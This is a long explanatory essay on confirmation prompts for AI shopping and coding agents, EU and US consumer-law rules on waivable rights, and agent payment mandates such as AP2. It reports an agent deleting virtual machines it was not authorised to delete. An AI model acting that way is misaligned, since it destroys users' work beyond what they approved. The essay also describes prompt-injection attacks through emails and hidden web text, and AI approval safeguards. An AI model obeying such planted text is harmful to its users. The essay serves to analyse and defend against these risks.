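OpenAI tested dots against this kind of persistence. In each of 100 runs, an agent received 500 emails, 166 of which were attacks. The attacking model knew the agent's confirmation policy. None of the attacks succeeded. In the runs OpenAI inspected, the agents commonly held back the risky action and notified or asked the user. This is encouraging, although 100 runs without a successful attack are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% per run.

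If an agent responds to a suspicious email by asking the user whether to act on it, safety depends on her answer. Suppose the email claims to come from her landlord and gives new bank details for the rent. The agent asks whether to pay. The amount is right and she was expecting to pay rent this week, so she could well say yes.

### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic writes that Claude Code users stop paying close attention to prompts over time, which it calls approval fatigue. That is plausible, but the 93% acceptance rate is weak evidence for it. If 95% of the proposed actions are fine, a user who reads every prompt and makes no mistakes will accept 95% of them. To measure attention, researchers would have to insert actions that users clearly don't want and count how many they refuse.

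Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, which suggests that people catch some of these actions in time. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 52 were refused, and the collection can't include actions that nobody noticed.

As users gain experience, they seem to stop checking each action in advance and instead watch for signs of trouble. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

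This works well for code because a developer can interrupt the agent after a bad edit and reverse it, but the landlord's email has already been sent by the time she sees that the tone was wrong. So a habit that makes sense for most of an agent's work may be wrong for the few actions that a fixed confirmation covers.

#### What older research on warnings found

Researchers studied how people react to computer warnings long before AI agents existed. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, and a quarter of Chrome's. But they clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, and a third of Firefox's.

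These results show that people do not ignore every warning. They also suggest that a warning's design matters, since users of two browsers reacted very differently to the same kind of problem, although the two groups may themselves have differed.

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) tested whether a better design can overcome habit. They repeatedly showed people a dialog with one field that contained nothing useful, then put critical information in that field. Some versions of the dialog kept users from continuing until they had given the field some attention. People who saw these versions were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who saw the ordinary dialog.

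A shopping agent could use the same idea by making the user tap the total before the "Allow" button works. The result may not fully apply to agents, because people already have a reason to be suspicious of a dialog about unfamiliar software. A user probably expects an agent's confirmation to be right, since she requested the errand herself.

Zhou and colleagues' 2025 experiment on supervising agents doesn't settle this either, because saving time on corrections is different from noticing a wrong recipient just before an email goes out.

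### Rare and specific questions

If people tire of prompts because there are too many, a product with only a few fixed confirmations has an advantage. A user in full-autonomy mode might see one question in an afternoon and would have more reason to read it than if it were the fortieth that day.

However, asking fewer questions usually means missing more dangerous actions. In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code runs a quick first check that flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, which would mean 850 interruptions per 10,000 if each flag led to a question. A slower second check reduces this to 40 but raises the share of overstepping actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. When an action is blocked, the agent first looks for a safer way to do the task. It stops to involve the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

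Fixed confirmations keep questions rare by covering only a short list of actions, without judging each action individually. This doesn't make the questions more likely to reveal a problem. If a user orders groceries every week and 1% of the orders are wrong, she will see one bad order about every two years, after approving about a hundred good ones. By then she may have learned to answer "yes" out of habit, even though the question appears only once a week.

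Details should help with this if they are the ones that could be wrong. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator named the recipient and purpose before sending an email, so the user could notice a wrong address. In another, it asked before deleting all the emails under a label but didn't say how many there were. A user who expected to delete two emails would probably stop on reading "delete 2,300 emails", but "all the emails" would sound right whether there were two or 2,300.

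In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol made a mistake that a specific question could have prevented. The user had authorised the deletion of remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. The user would readily have approved a question like "Delete the three virtual machines?", but "Delete machines 5, 6 and 7?" would have shown them the mistake.

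For purchases, the confirmation question should give the shop, the items and their quantities, the total, and any renewal or cancellation terms. For messages, it should show the recipient's full address, the text and the attachments. For deletions, it should give the number of files, where they are, and whether a backup exists. Users are unlikely to read a list of 400 file names, so the program should put the unusual ones first, such as recently edited files or files that the user didn't name.

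The source of the details in a confirmation also matters, because a hijacked model can describe an email the attacker wants sent as a reply to the landlord. The program around the model can avoid this by copying the recipient from the email it is about to send and the file list from the disk. This is harder on a web page, where the purchase total may be only text on the screen, so a hand-off is safer there.

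None of the studies above compares a confirmation that people can switch off with one that they can't. Users may take the questions seriously if they know that the agent still stops only for payments, messages and permanent deletions, or they may resent being asked after they have said they don't want to be, and approve without looking. An experiment could test this by having people run errands with an agent for several weeks, with and without the option to switch confirmations off, while the researchers changed a few of the orders, recipients and file lists. The number of changes that each group caught would show whether the fixed confirmation protects users.

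## Which consumer rights cannot be signed away, and why?

Long before AI agents existed, consumer law had protections that people could not switch off. Most rules of contract law are defaults, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise, but mandatory rules apply whatever the parties agree. In the European Union, for example, online shoppers can return most goods within 14 days even if they promised the shop that they wouldn't. People can waive some other rights only after something has gone wrong, and others only through a procedure that is hard to complete without thinking.

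### Rights that no agreement removes

The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), better known as the Consumer Rights Directive, lets people who buy something online withdraw from the contract within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period runs from delivery. Under Article 25, consumers may not waive this right, and a contract term that "directly or indirectly" waives or restricts it doesn't bind them. Shops may offer more generous terms.

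Suppose a shop takes €2 off a €40 kettle if the buyer ticks a box giving up her right to return it. She ticks the box, then decides a week after delivery that the kettle is too noisy. She can still withdraw from the purchase. The shop must refund what she paid, including standard delivery, within 14 days of hearing from her, though it can wait until she has returned the kettle or shown that she has sent it. She normally pays the return postage, and she owes the shop something if she used the kettle more than was needed to test it. If the shop never told her about the right to withdraw, she has up to 12 months longer to use it.

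The right of withdrawal has exceptions, including food that spoils quickly, goods made to the buyer's specifications and hotel rooms for particular dates, probably because the seller may not be able to sell them to anyone else. If an agent orders too much milk, for example, the user has no right of withdrawal to give up.

The ban on waiver is older than the current directive. Article 12 of the European Union's *Directive 97/7/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1997) already applied it to distance contracts. An amendment, whose text appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204* (2022), extends the ban to financial services sold at a distance. The amendment applies from 19 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Consumer rights directive*.

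Since the same date, consumers must be able to withdraw from a purchase on the website or app where they made it, according to the European Consumer Centres Network's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026). *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* (De Smedt, 2026) describes the "withdrawal button" as a two-step process, so even cancelling a purchase takes more than one click.

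The US Congress wrote a similar rule for electronic payments in 1978. Under section 914 of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (United States Code, *Waiver of rights*, 2024), no agreement between a consumer and "any other person" may waive the consumer's rights under the Act. A bank couldn't, for instance, make its customers bear the whole loss from a stolen debit card by having them agree to it when they open an account. BankersOnline's *You can't change Reg E because you want*, a Q&A page for bank staff, advises that a bank can't reduce these rights, even in its agreement.

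Section 914 makes exceptions for agreements that give the consumer more protection than the Act does and for waivers given to settle a dispute. If a customer claims that a thief took $900 and the bank disputes it, she can accept $600 and drop the rest of the claim. By then she knows how much money is missing and can judge how strong her case is.

A waiver that has no legal effect can still do harm, because the buyer of the kettle may believe that ticking the box ended her right and never try to use it. Some lawmakers have therefore gone further than Article 25 and made it illegal to ask for a waiver. *Waiver not permitted* (2011), a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations that protects US homeowners who seek help with mortgages they can't pay, prohibits even attempting to obtain one. The European Union's *Imperative nature of this Directive* (2014), an article on credit agreements, bans waivers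 and also requires governments to make sure that lenders can't avoid the rules by the way they word a contract.

### A chance to correct mistakes

The closest legal parallel to a confirmation is section 10 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that most states have adopted. It deals with a person who makes a mistake while using another party's "electronic agent", which in 1999 meant something like a shop's automated ordering system. Suppose someone wants 100 widgets, types 1,000 and sends the order before noticing. She can escape the order if the system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, and if she meets three conditions once she learns of it:

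- She promptly tells the seller about the error and that she didn't intend to be bound by the order.
- She takes reasonable steps to return whatever she received, or to destroy it if the seller tells her to.
- She hasn't used the goods or gained any benefit from them.

The *Maine Revised Statutes* prohibit the parties from changing this by agreement, and the Illinois General Assembly adopted the same ban in 2021.

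The section doesn't require the seller to ask the buyer anything. If the seller's system shows her everything she entered and lets her correct it, she can't use the section to get out of the order. If it doesn't, the seller bears the risk of her typing errors, and no contract clause can shift that risk to her.

The drafters defend this in their official comment. They wanted to give businesses a reason to build safeguards, and they made the conditions strict so that buyers couldn't profit from the rule. Since a seller can comply so easily, they saw no reason to let it contract out of the rule. That argument is good when applied to a one-off order, where the screen costs the seller very little and takes the buyer a few seconds. The drafters didn't consider a buyer who places fifty orders a day and would rather skip the screen.

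The protection is also modest. The buyer must have had an opportunity to correct the error, but nobody has to check that she used it, so a screen she clicks through without reading is enough. The protection may not help with purchases of information, because according to the comment, mere access to information can count as a benefit, and someone who has read a paid report can't give that back. The section also covers only the individual's own errors. Errors by automated systems, which could well include a wrong order by the buyer's own AI agent, are left to the ordinary law of mistake.

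Article 11 of the European Union's Electronic Commerce Directive, adopted in 2000, requires online shops to give customers "appropriate, effective and accessible technical means" of finding and correcting input errors before they place an order. The shop must also acknowledge the order without undue delay. Article 10 requires the shop to explain how to correct errors before the customer orders.

Only parties who are not consumers may agree to skip these steps. The legal commentary *EU Digital Law. Art 11 E-Commerce D. Placing of the order* (Arroyo Amayuelas, 2025) quotes Article 11 with the same exception. A restaurant could therefore arrange with its wholesaler to order supplies without a correction step. But the restaurant's owner can't make the same arrangement with an online grocer when she shops for her home, even though she understands just as well what she is giving up. The US section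 instead protects any individual, so it may also cover a self-employed baker who mistypes an order for flour.

The two laws also differ in their consequences. A shop that labels its order button wrongly can't hold the consumer to the order, but Article 11 doesn't give a customer the right to cancel if the shop offered no correction step. The directive leaves penalties to national governments. The European duty to offer a correction step also doesn't apply to contracts made entirely by email, where there is no order form to check.

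### Waiver only after the event

The Uniform Commercial Code is another model law that US states adopt, sometimes with changes. Part of it covers loans secured by property, such as a car loan that lets the lender repossess the car if the borrower stops paying. The borrower normally has a right to notice before the lender sells the car. She also has a right to redeem it, or get it back by paying what she owes. In some cases she can insist that the lender sell the car instead of keeping it.

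Under Section 9-624, the borrower can waive the notice, or the right to insist on a sale, only in an agreement she makes and signs after she has defaulted. A waiver in the original loan contract has no effect.

When she takes out the loan, she expects to repay it, so giving up the notice seems harmless. After the default, she knows what the car is worth, how much she owes and whether her brother might lend her the money to redeem it. She may then have a good reason to waive the notice. If the lender has found a buyer who will pay a good price today, a quick sale could leave her with a smaller debt.

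But she may be desperate by then. She has lost her car and owes money to the company that wants her signature, and section 9-624 doesn't require the lender to offer her anything in return. The Iowa Legislature's *Waiver*, which follows the uniform text, doesn't let a borrower waive the right to redeem, even after default, if the loan and the property are for personal or household use. The Illinois General Assembly's *Waiver*, in force in its present form since January 2025, has no such exception. So a borrower in either state can give up the notice once she has defaulted, but in Illinois she can also give up the chance to get her car back.

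The states' wording also differs in a smaller way. The New York State Senate's *Waiver* (2014) refers to an agreement "authenticated after default", while Iowa and Illinois now use "signed". In all three, the main safeguard is that the borrower agrees after default. A signature by itself would add little, since she also signed the original loan contract.

### Waiver in the consumer's own words

An American homeowner who borrows against the home she lives in usually has three business days to cancel, but this right doesn't cover the loan she used to buy the home. The rule is part of Regulation Z, which implements the federal Truth in Lending Act. The lender can't pay out the money until the three days are over, unless the homeowner waives her right to cancel. According to the law firm Akerman, both the right and the option to waive it date to 1968.

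Waiving the right to cancel is deliberately awkward. As of 10 July 2026, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Right of rescission*, the homeowner must need the loan for a "bona fide personal financial emergency". She must give the lender a dated written statement that describes the emergency and specifically waives the right, and everyone entitled to cancel must sign it. The regulation prohibits printed forms.

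The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, adds in its official interpretation that the emergency must be one the borrower has to deal with before the three days end. A waiver doesn't automatically protect the lender from liability, so the lender has a reason to read the borrower's statement and takes a risk if it accepts an unconvincing one. The rules for couples also make it harder to waive the right to cancel than to use it, because either spouse can cancel the loan for both of them but both must sign a waiver.

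These formalities became a problem in the summer of 1993, when floods damaged homes across the American Midwest and many people needed to borrow for repairs at the same time. The Federal Reserve Board's *Truth in Lending* (1993) let lenders in the official disaster areas use printed waiver forms, and treated any immediate need for money there as a personal emergency. Borrowers still had to sign and date the waiver. The exception for each area expired a year after the government declared it a major disaster area. The Board had done the same in November 1992 for people affected by two hurricanes and by the unrest in Los Angeles.

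The Board explained that the three days give people time to reflect on the terms, because they could lose their homes if they default. They still face that risk after a flood. But the ban on printed forms works best when waivers are rare. When a whole county has the same emergency, requiring each person to describe it individually does little good and delays those who urgently need to repair their roofs.

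A neighbouring rule in the 2021 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations let borrowers waive the waiting period before certain mortgages only after they had received the lender's disclosures about the cost of the loan, so they couldn't give up the time to consider that information before seeing it. Borrowers also had to write the same kind of emergency statement.

The Federal Trade Commission's cooling-off rule, which covers door-to-door sales, follows the same model. Buyers get three business days to cancel, and the seller can't put a waiver into the contract. But a family whose boiler fails can call a salesman to the house and get a new one immediately if the buyer gives him a signed and dated statement, in her own handwriting, that describes the emergency and waives the right to cancel.

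The EU requires much less formality for digital content, such as a downloaded film. The buyer loses the right of withdrawal once the download begins if she agreed beforehand to an immediate start, acknowledged that she would lose the right, and received the seller's confirmation of both. If the seller skips any of these steps, she can still withdraw and owes nothing for the film, even if she has watched it. This rule is technically an exception to the right of withdrawal and not a waiver, so it doesn't conflict with Article 25.

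In practice, a seller can collect the agreement and the acknowledgement with one sentence and a tick box. The buyer doesn't have to explain why they want the film tonight. This makes sense for a €4 film, which the buyer could otherwise watch and then return. But the same box appears on every purchase, and probably few people consider each time whether they might want their money back. A homeowner who has to describe her leaking roof in writing is more likely to notice that she is giving up a right.

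### Why a signature isn't always enough

The simplest reason to refuse a waiver is that the consumer may not know she has given one. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Electronic commerce and contractual obligations* (2020) summarises a case about Content Services, a company that sold access to software online, some of it free elsewhere. Before ordering, users had to fill in a registration form and tick a box to accept the company's terms and give up their right of withdrawal. The information about that right was behind a link. The court held in 2012 that a link was not enough to give consumers the information the law required.

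If most buyers don't read the terms, a shop can make them worse without losing customers, and a shop that offers better terms gains nothing. A mandatory rule protects buyers who don't read the terms, but it also binds the buyer who has read and understood them and would rather have the €2 than the protection. Letting her waive the rule would require evidence that she understood the terms, which a handwritten statement might provide but a tick-box doesn't.

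Lawmakers also worry about bargaining power. A customer can't negotiate with her bank over the standard agreement, so her signature shows only that she wanted an account. Economists commonly reply that a powerful company that has to grant a right can raise its price to cover it, so the customer may pay for a protection she didn't want. This argument is strongest where customers would notice the price and weaker where they have no alternative.

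Besides banning waivers, a law can protect consumers from pressure by forbidding companies to require something that consumers may still agree to. Under section 913 of the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a lender may not make a loan conditional on automatic repayments from the borrower's account, but the borrower can still choose to repay that way.

People may also understand a waiver but misjudge how likely they are to need the right they are giving up. Somebody taking out a loan tends to think about what she will do with the money, not about what happens if she loses her job. The rules on secured loans therefore postpone the choice until the risk is real, and Regulation Z makes her wait. Both rest on the assumption that she will judge better later. That seems reasonable for a loan she agreed to under pressure from a salesman, but less obviously so for someone who has taken out five such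 loans and repaid them all.

A waiver can harm people who didn't sign it. If one spouse could waive the right to cancel a loan against the family home, the other could lose the home without agreeing to the risk, which is why Regulation Z requires both to sign the waiver. Similarly, if most of a shop's customers agreed to bear the cost of their own typing errors, the shop would have little reason to build a correction screen, and customers who hadn't agreed would have to do without one too.

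Finally, a seller that can ask for a waiver may ask every customer for one. Suppose a shop saves €2 per sale when buyers give up the right to return a kettle. If it requires the waiver from everyone, it can advertise a lower price, and its competitors may have to do the same to stay near the top of price comparisons. Soon no shop sells kettles that buyers can return, even if many buyers would have paid €2 for the right. This argument depends on buyers comparing prices more carefully than return policies. It also explains the ban on printed forms better than the other reasons do, because a lender can easily add a form to every loan file but would struggle to get waivers from all its borrowers if each had to describe a real emergency.

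### The case for letting buyers choose

A right of withdrawal costs sellers money even when every buyer uses it honestly, because a used product is worth less. But it helps buyers, who can learn about a product by trying it. The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Eric Posner analyse this trade-off in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law* (2011). The best rule depends on how large the two effects are, which differs between a kettle, a wedding dress and a laptop.

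Suppose a kettle costs €40 and a returned one is worth €20 to the shop. One buyer finds it so noisy that it is worth only €10 to her. If she returns it, there is a gain of €10, because it is worth €10 more to the shop than to her. Another buyer finds it worth €30, less than she hoped. With a full refund she returns it too, because €40 is more than €30. This return wastes €10, because the kettle was worth €10 more to her than to the shop.

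If buyers had to pay for the loss in value, they would get back €20, and only the first buyer would return the kettle. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, they pay only for handling beyond what they needed to test the product, so the shop bears the loss from ordinary testing. If 10 of every 100 kettles come back, the shop loses 10 × €20 = €200, or €2 for each kettle it sells, and will probably try to add that to the price. A buyer who already has the same kettle at work and knows she likes it would then pay €2 for a right she won't use.

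Ben-Shahar and Posner therefore prefer a right of withdrawal that the parties can change by agreement to a mandatory one. If customers value the right at more than it costs, sellers have a reason to offer it. Many American shops accept returns although no general law requires them to. This is a serious objection to mandatory withdrawal rights, but it holds only if customers notice when the right is missing. They may well notice a shop's return policy, but they are less likely to notice a clause about who bears the loss from a stolen debit card.

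In *Why Withdrawal Rights?* (2011), the German legal scholar Horst Eidenmüller accepts a mandatory right of withdrawal for doorstep sales, because a salesman at the door can surprise or pressure people into buying something they don't want. Online shoppers can take as long as they like, and they know that they can't touch the product before buying it. Eidenmüller would let them choose whether to buy with a right of withdrawal or without one, so that people who want the right pay for it.

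EU law is already stricter about doorstep sales in one respect. Since a 2019 amendment to the Consumer Rights Directive, national governments may extend the withdrawal period from 14 to 30 days for contracts that result from a trader's unsolicited visit to someone's home. But the EU hasn't accepted the other half of Eidenmüller's argument, and the 14-day withdrawal right remains mandatory for online purchases.

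When a right is optional, the people most likely to use it are also the most likely to pay for it, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose the shop charges €2 extra for the right to return a kettle, which would cover its costs if all 100 buyers paid. If only 50 pay and all 10 returns come from them, the right costs the shop €4 per paying buyer. When the shop raises the charge to €4, some of the buyers who were fairly sure about the kettle drop out, and the cost per remaining buyer rises again. In the worst case, nobody can buy the right at a reasonable price, although most people would have been happy to pay €2. A mandatory right prevents this, but buyers who never return anything have to help pay for it.

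This effect is stronger when people can better predict their own returns. If the noisy kettle surprises everyone equally, the buyers who pay for the right return no more kettles than the others would, and Eidenmüller's proposal works. It would work less well for clothes, because some people routinely order three sizes and send back two, though one might think it fair that those people pay more.

### Making people mean it

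Lawmakers can decide how people opt out of a right, as well as whether they can. The American law professor Ian Ayres calls the rules for opting out "altering rules" in *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012). They determine what the parties must do or say to replace a default rule. Lawmakers can make this easy, so that anyone who wants a different arrangement gets it. They can also add steps that help people understand what they are doing, or that discourage them from opting out.

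To make sure that people understand the consequences of opting out, Ayres suggests that the law could teach them and then test them. A buyer might have to answer correctly whether she can return a kettle because it doesn't suit her kitchen. (She can't, but her rights if it doesn't work are separate.) To discourage people from opting out, the law can make it slow or unpleasant. A long form does that even if the people who complete it learn nothing.

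Regulation Z does some of both. Describing an emergency makes a borrower think about whether she has one, and the ban on printed forms prevents the lender from handing her a ready-made description. A loan officer could still dictate one for her to write down, but a lender would find it hard to do that with every customer without anybody noticing that the descriptions were identical. Claude Code's command-line flag for skipping approvals, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, is a milder software version of the same idea, because the user has to type the warning herself.

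Ayres's approach addresses several of the reasons for mandatory rules while still allowing some people to waive them. A procedure that really tests understanding deals with unread terms, and waivers are less likely to become routine if the seller can't complete the procedure for the customer. The approach helps less with misjudgement, because a person can understand a risk and still be too optimistic about it. It doesn't protect other people who would bear the loss unless the procedure includes them, as the rule about both spouses' signatures does.

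The effort of waiving a right also has to be in proportion to the transaction. If a borrower needs $50,000 to stop her house from flooding, ten minutes spent writing a statement are no obstacle. If the buyer of the kettle values her time at €20 an hour, ten minutes cost her about €3.30, more than the €2 she would save. She would never write the statement, so the right would be mandatory in practice even though the law let her waive it. She might write one if it covered every purchase she made that year, but then she would be signing before she knew what she was going to buy, which is the kind of waiver that the rules on secured loans were written to prevent.

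## Can a user approve purchases in advance?

A user can approve a purchase before she knows which shop will sell her the goods or what it will charge. Payment companies are building systems for this, and neither EU nor US law forbids it in general. But some legal protections apply when the user orders or pays, and she may lose them if an agent buys while she is asleep. She can still return most goods bought online in the EU, but her bank may owe her nothing if the agent stayed within the limits she set.

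Suppose a user sees running shoes for €130 and tells her agent to buy them if the price drops below €100. Three weeks later, at four in the morning, the price falls to €95 and the agent places the order.

### The EU order button

Under Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive, an online shop must show the buyer the main features of the product and the total price directly before she orders, and make sure she explicitly acknowledges that she will have to pay. If she orders by pressing a button, the button must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Otherwise the order doesn't bind her.

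The Court of Justice reads this strictly. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a guest booked four double rooms in a German hotel through Booking.com by clicking a button labelled "complete booking". He didn't turn up, and the hotel charged him €2,240. The court held that only the words on the button count, even if the rest of the page makes the price clear. It left the German court to decide whether people understand "booking" as a promise to pay.

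In *Conny* (2024), a tenant used a website to hire a company that recovers excess rent from landlords. He owed a fee only if the company succeeded. The court held that the order button needs the proper label even if the customer has to pay only when a later condition is met.

An advance approval such as "buy the shoes if they drop below €100" is also conditional. If a shop offered this as a feature of its own website, the user would accept a conditional duty to pay when she set it up, so *Conny* suggests that the shop would need a properly labelled button at that point. The answer is less clear when she gives the instruction to her own agent, because she hasn't yet ordered anything from a shop.

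Amazon's Dash Button was a small plastic button that let customers reorder a product without looking at a screen. They chose the product, such as washing powder, in an app beforehand. In January 2019 the Higher Regional Court in Munich ruled that the button broke the German version of these rules because it lacked the required label and customers didn't see the price just before pressing it. Choosing the product in advance did not replace that information.

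### If the agent presses the button

Neither of the two European rulings involved an AI agent, and there are two plausible views of what happens when an agent clicks a correctly labelled button.

On one view, an agent's click counts as the user's. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts proposals for European legislation, supports the general principle in its *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* (December 2023). It argues that a shop owes consumers the same information whether or not they use a "digital assistant", even if only the assistant processes it. By that reasoning, a shop that labels its order button correctly has met its obligation. Shops have a good argument for this view because they often can't tell whether the customer or an agent is clicking, and a customer could otherwise escape any order by claiming that her agent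 had placed it.

On the other view, only a person can acknowledge a duty to pay. The label on the order button is a warning meant to make people pause, and an agent doesn't need it. The directive's ban on waivers covers the order button as well as the right of withdrawal. The ban would be easy to get around if a user could avoid the warning by having software click for her.

The first view seems better for an ordinary website, because the directive specifies how the shop must label its button and the shop has complied. The second is stronger when the agent orders through a direct connection to the shop's system, without a button. The shop must still make sure that the consumer acknowledges the duty to pay "when placing" the order. Even if she signed a statement with the right wording, she did so three weeks earlier, not when the order was placed.

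The Portuguese consumer group DECO argues in its *Position Paper DFA* (2025) that consumers are too often unaware that a chatbot or virtual assistant has made a contract for them, perhaps because of a default setting. It wants explicit consent mechanisms for such contracts. The user in the shoe example did ask for the shoes, but DECO's worry would apply if her agent also accepted a €5-a-month membership to get the lower price.

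The European Law Institute's interim report also proposes adapting the correction step that online shops must offer before an order, so that either the consumer or her digital assistant could find and correct input errors. This would work for a typing error. But if the agent has misinterpreted the request as one for ten cartons of milk, it will find ten cartons in the basket and correct nothing.

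### Strong customer authentication

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, banks must normally check that the customer herself is making an online payment. This check, called strong customer authentication, requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. Her approval applies only to a particular amount and payee. If she approves €95 for one shop, the code this generates won't work for €105 or for another shop.

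An agent can prepare a payment and wait for the user to approve it in her banking app. But if she asks it to buy shoes when they are discounted, and the discount appears three weeks later at four in the morning, she won't answer. She couldn't easily have approved the payment when she made the request, because nobody knew the amount. EU rules partly solve this problem for card deposits, such as those at hotels, by letting the customer approve a sum for the bank to block before anyone knows the final bill. That would work badly for the shoes, because it would tie up her money while she waited for a discount that might never come.

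There are also exemptions under which a bank may let a payment through without authentication:

- **Small payments.** Each can be up to €30. The exemption ends when payments since the last authentication exceed €100 in total or five in number, depending on which the bank counts.
- **Low-risk payments.** The limit is €500, but it depends on how much fraud the payment company has. For online card payments, a fraud rate of 0.13% allows exemptions up to €100, while the €500 limit requires a rate of 0.01%.
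- **Trusted payees.** The customer can put a shop on a list at her bank, which requires authentication once.
- **Repeated payments.** After the first, a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee needs no further authentication.

The €95 shoes could qualify as a low-risk payment. The bank can still insist on authentication, so the agent can't rely on an exemption.

EU law therefore already allows some small purchases without separate approval, much like the spending caps discussed earlier. But for the low-risk exemption, payment companies look for signs of theft, such as an unfamiliar device, an unusual location or strange spending. An agent that orders the wrong shoes from the user's own laptop may show none of these.

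A shop can also charge a stored card under an earlier agreement, as many subscription services do. The customer authenticates when she makes the agreement, and the shop starts the later payments without her. An agent's purchases fit this model if she has a standing arrangement with a particular grocer, but less well if the agent chooses a new shop each time.

The EU is replacing much of the 2015 directive with a regulation, on which the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025. The new rules include a transition period, so the directive still governs purchases made in 2026. The UK kept the same authentication rules after Brexit. The British government said in its National Payments Vision of November 2024 that it wanted to move them into the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, where the regulator could make them less prescriptive. Looser rules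 might give banks more freedom to accept advance approval if they can show that it controls fraud equally well.

### One purchase through Google's protocol

Payment mandates are meant to replace the last click with a record of what the user approved. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 as a common standard for agents, shops and payment companies. More than 60 firms supported it at launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that developed the passkey standard.

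AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes purchases with the user present and absent. If she is present when the agent buys the shoes, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket. The shop returns the order details with a digital signature, so nobody can change them later without detection.
2. The agent prepares two mandates. A checkout mandate covers what she is buying, and a payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card. Both contain a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the shop's signed order.
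3. A "trusted surface" shows her the details. This is a screen that must run on ordinary code, not a language model. She approves them, for example with her fingerprint, and the screen creates the signed mandates.
4. The company that manages her card details checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token, a substitute for the card number.
5. The shop checks that the checkout mandate matches the order and takes the payment. She gets signed receipts through the agent.

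This confirmation takes its details from an order signed by the shop, which is a more reliable source than an agent's own summary.

If a user wants an agent to buy shoes while she is away, the agent first repeats back its interpretation of her request. She then signs "open" mandates, which set conditions instead of naming one order. The checkout mandate can list acceptable shops, items and quantities. The payment mandate can limit the amount, the total budget, the payees, the card, the dates and how often the agent may pay. Both mandates contain a key that identifies the agent, so another agent that copies them can't use them.

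When the price drops, the agent gets a signed order from the shop, then creates "closed" mandates for that order and signs them with its own key. It submits these with the conditions she signed. The shop checks the conditions on the goods, and the company that manages her card checks those on the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input.

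This is much better than telling an agent to spend no more than €100. Hidden text on a web page might lead the agent to try to buy a €90 gift card, but the program would reject the purchase because the gift card isn't on the list of shoes. The checks would also stop the agent from ordering ten cartons of milk if the user had signed for one. But the agent drafts the conditions, so if it writes "ten" in them, the user has to notice the mistake before signing.

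The conditions also cover only part of what a buyer cares about. In one of AP2's sample purchases, the shop's order includes a 30-day return policy, but the mandate that the user signed limits only the shop, the item and the quantity, so an order with no returns would also have met those limits. Developers can define further conditions, but the shop's software then has to support them. Some wishes are difficult to express as conditions, such as AP2's example of a user who wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000 "close to the main stage".

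If the shop isn't sure that an order meets the user's conditions, it can send the purchase back to her for approval, even if she didn't want to be asked.

AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandate lasts an hour, but hers would have to last for weeks, and in that time she might buy the same shoes in town and forget about the agent. To prevent duplicate orders, AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate unless the shop or card company has rejected the previous one. A hijacked agent might ignore this rule, so the card company would need to keep its own record.

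AP2 makes the mandates available as evidence in disputes but does not specify how to resolve a dispute. A mandate can also be weaker evidence than one signed by the user, because AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key after the user approves. Such a mandate shows what the provider recorded, so if the user says that the screen showed something else, the best evidence may come from the company she is complaining about.

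Visa and Mastercard announced their own schemes, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, in April 2025. Both give an approved agent a token instead of the card number. The token can limit which agent pays and how much it spends, even if the shop doesn't support AP2. But the token alone doesn't show whether the agent put the right shoes in the basket.

To fill this gap, Mastercard has worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a signed record of the user's instructions. *Agent Payments Protocol*, on the unofficial site Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, reports that Mastercard has also contributed Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance and that Visa's agent payments reached ChatGPT by June 2026. The two approaches can work together. The token pays for the order, and the mandate records why the agent was allowed to place it.

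### Returns don't depend on the click

The EU's 14-day right of withdrawal is the protection that advance approval weakens least. The 14 days start when the shoes are delivered, not when they are ordered, so it doesn't matter whether the user was awake when the agent placed the order. The European Law Institute argues that a person who uses a digital assistant remains a consumer, with all the usual rights.

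But this right does not cover concert tickets or hotel rooms, which people may especially want an agent to buy quickly. For these, a confirmation just before the order may be the user's last chance to avoid a mistake without relying on the seller's goodwill. Advance approval is therefore much safer for the shoes than for the concert tickets, even at the same price.

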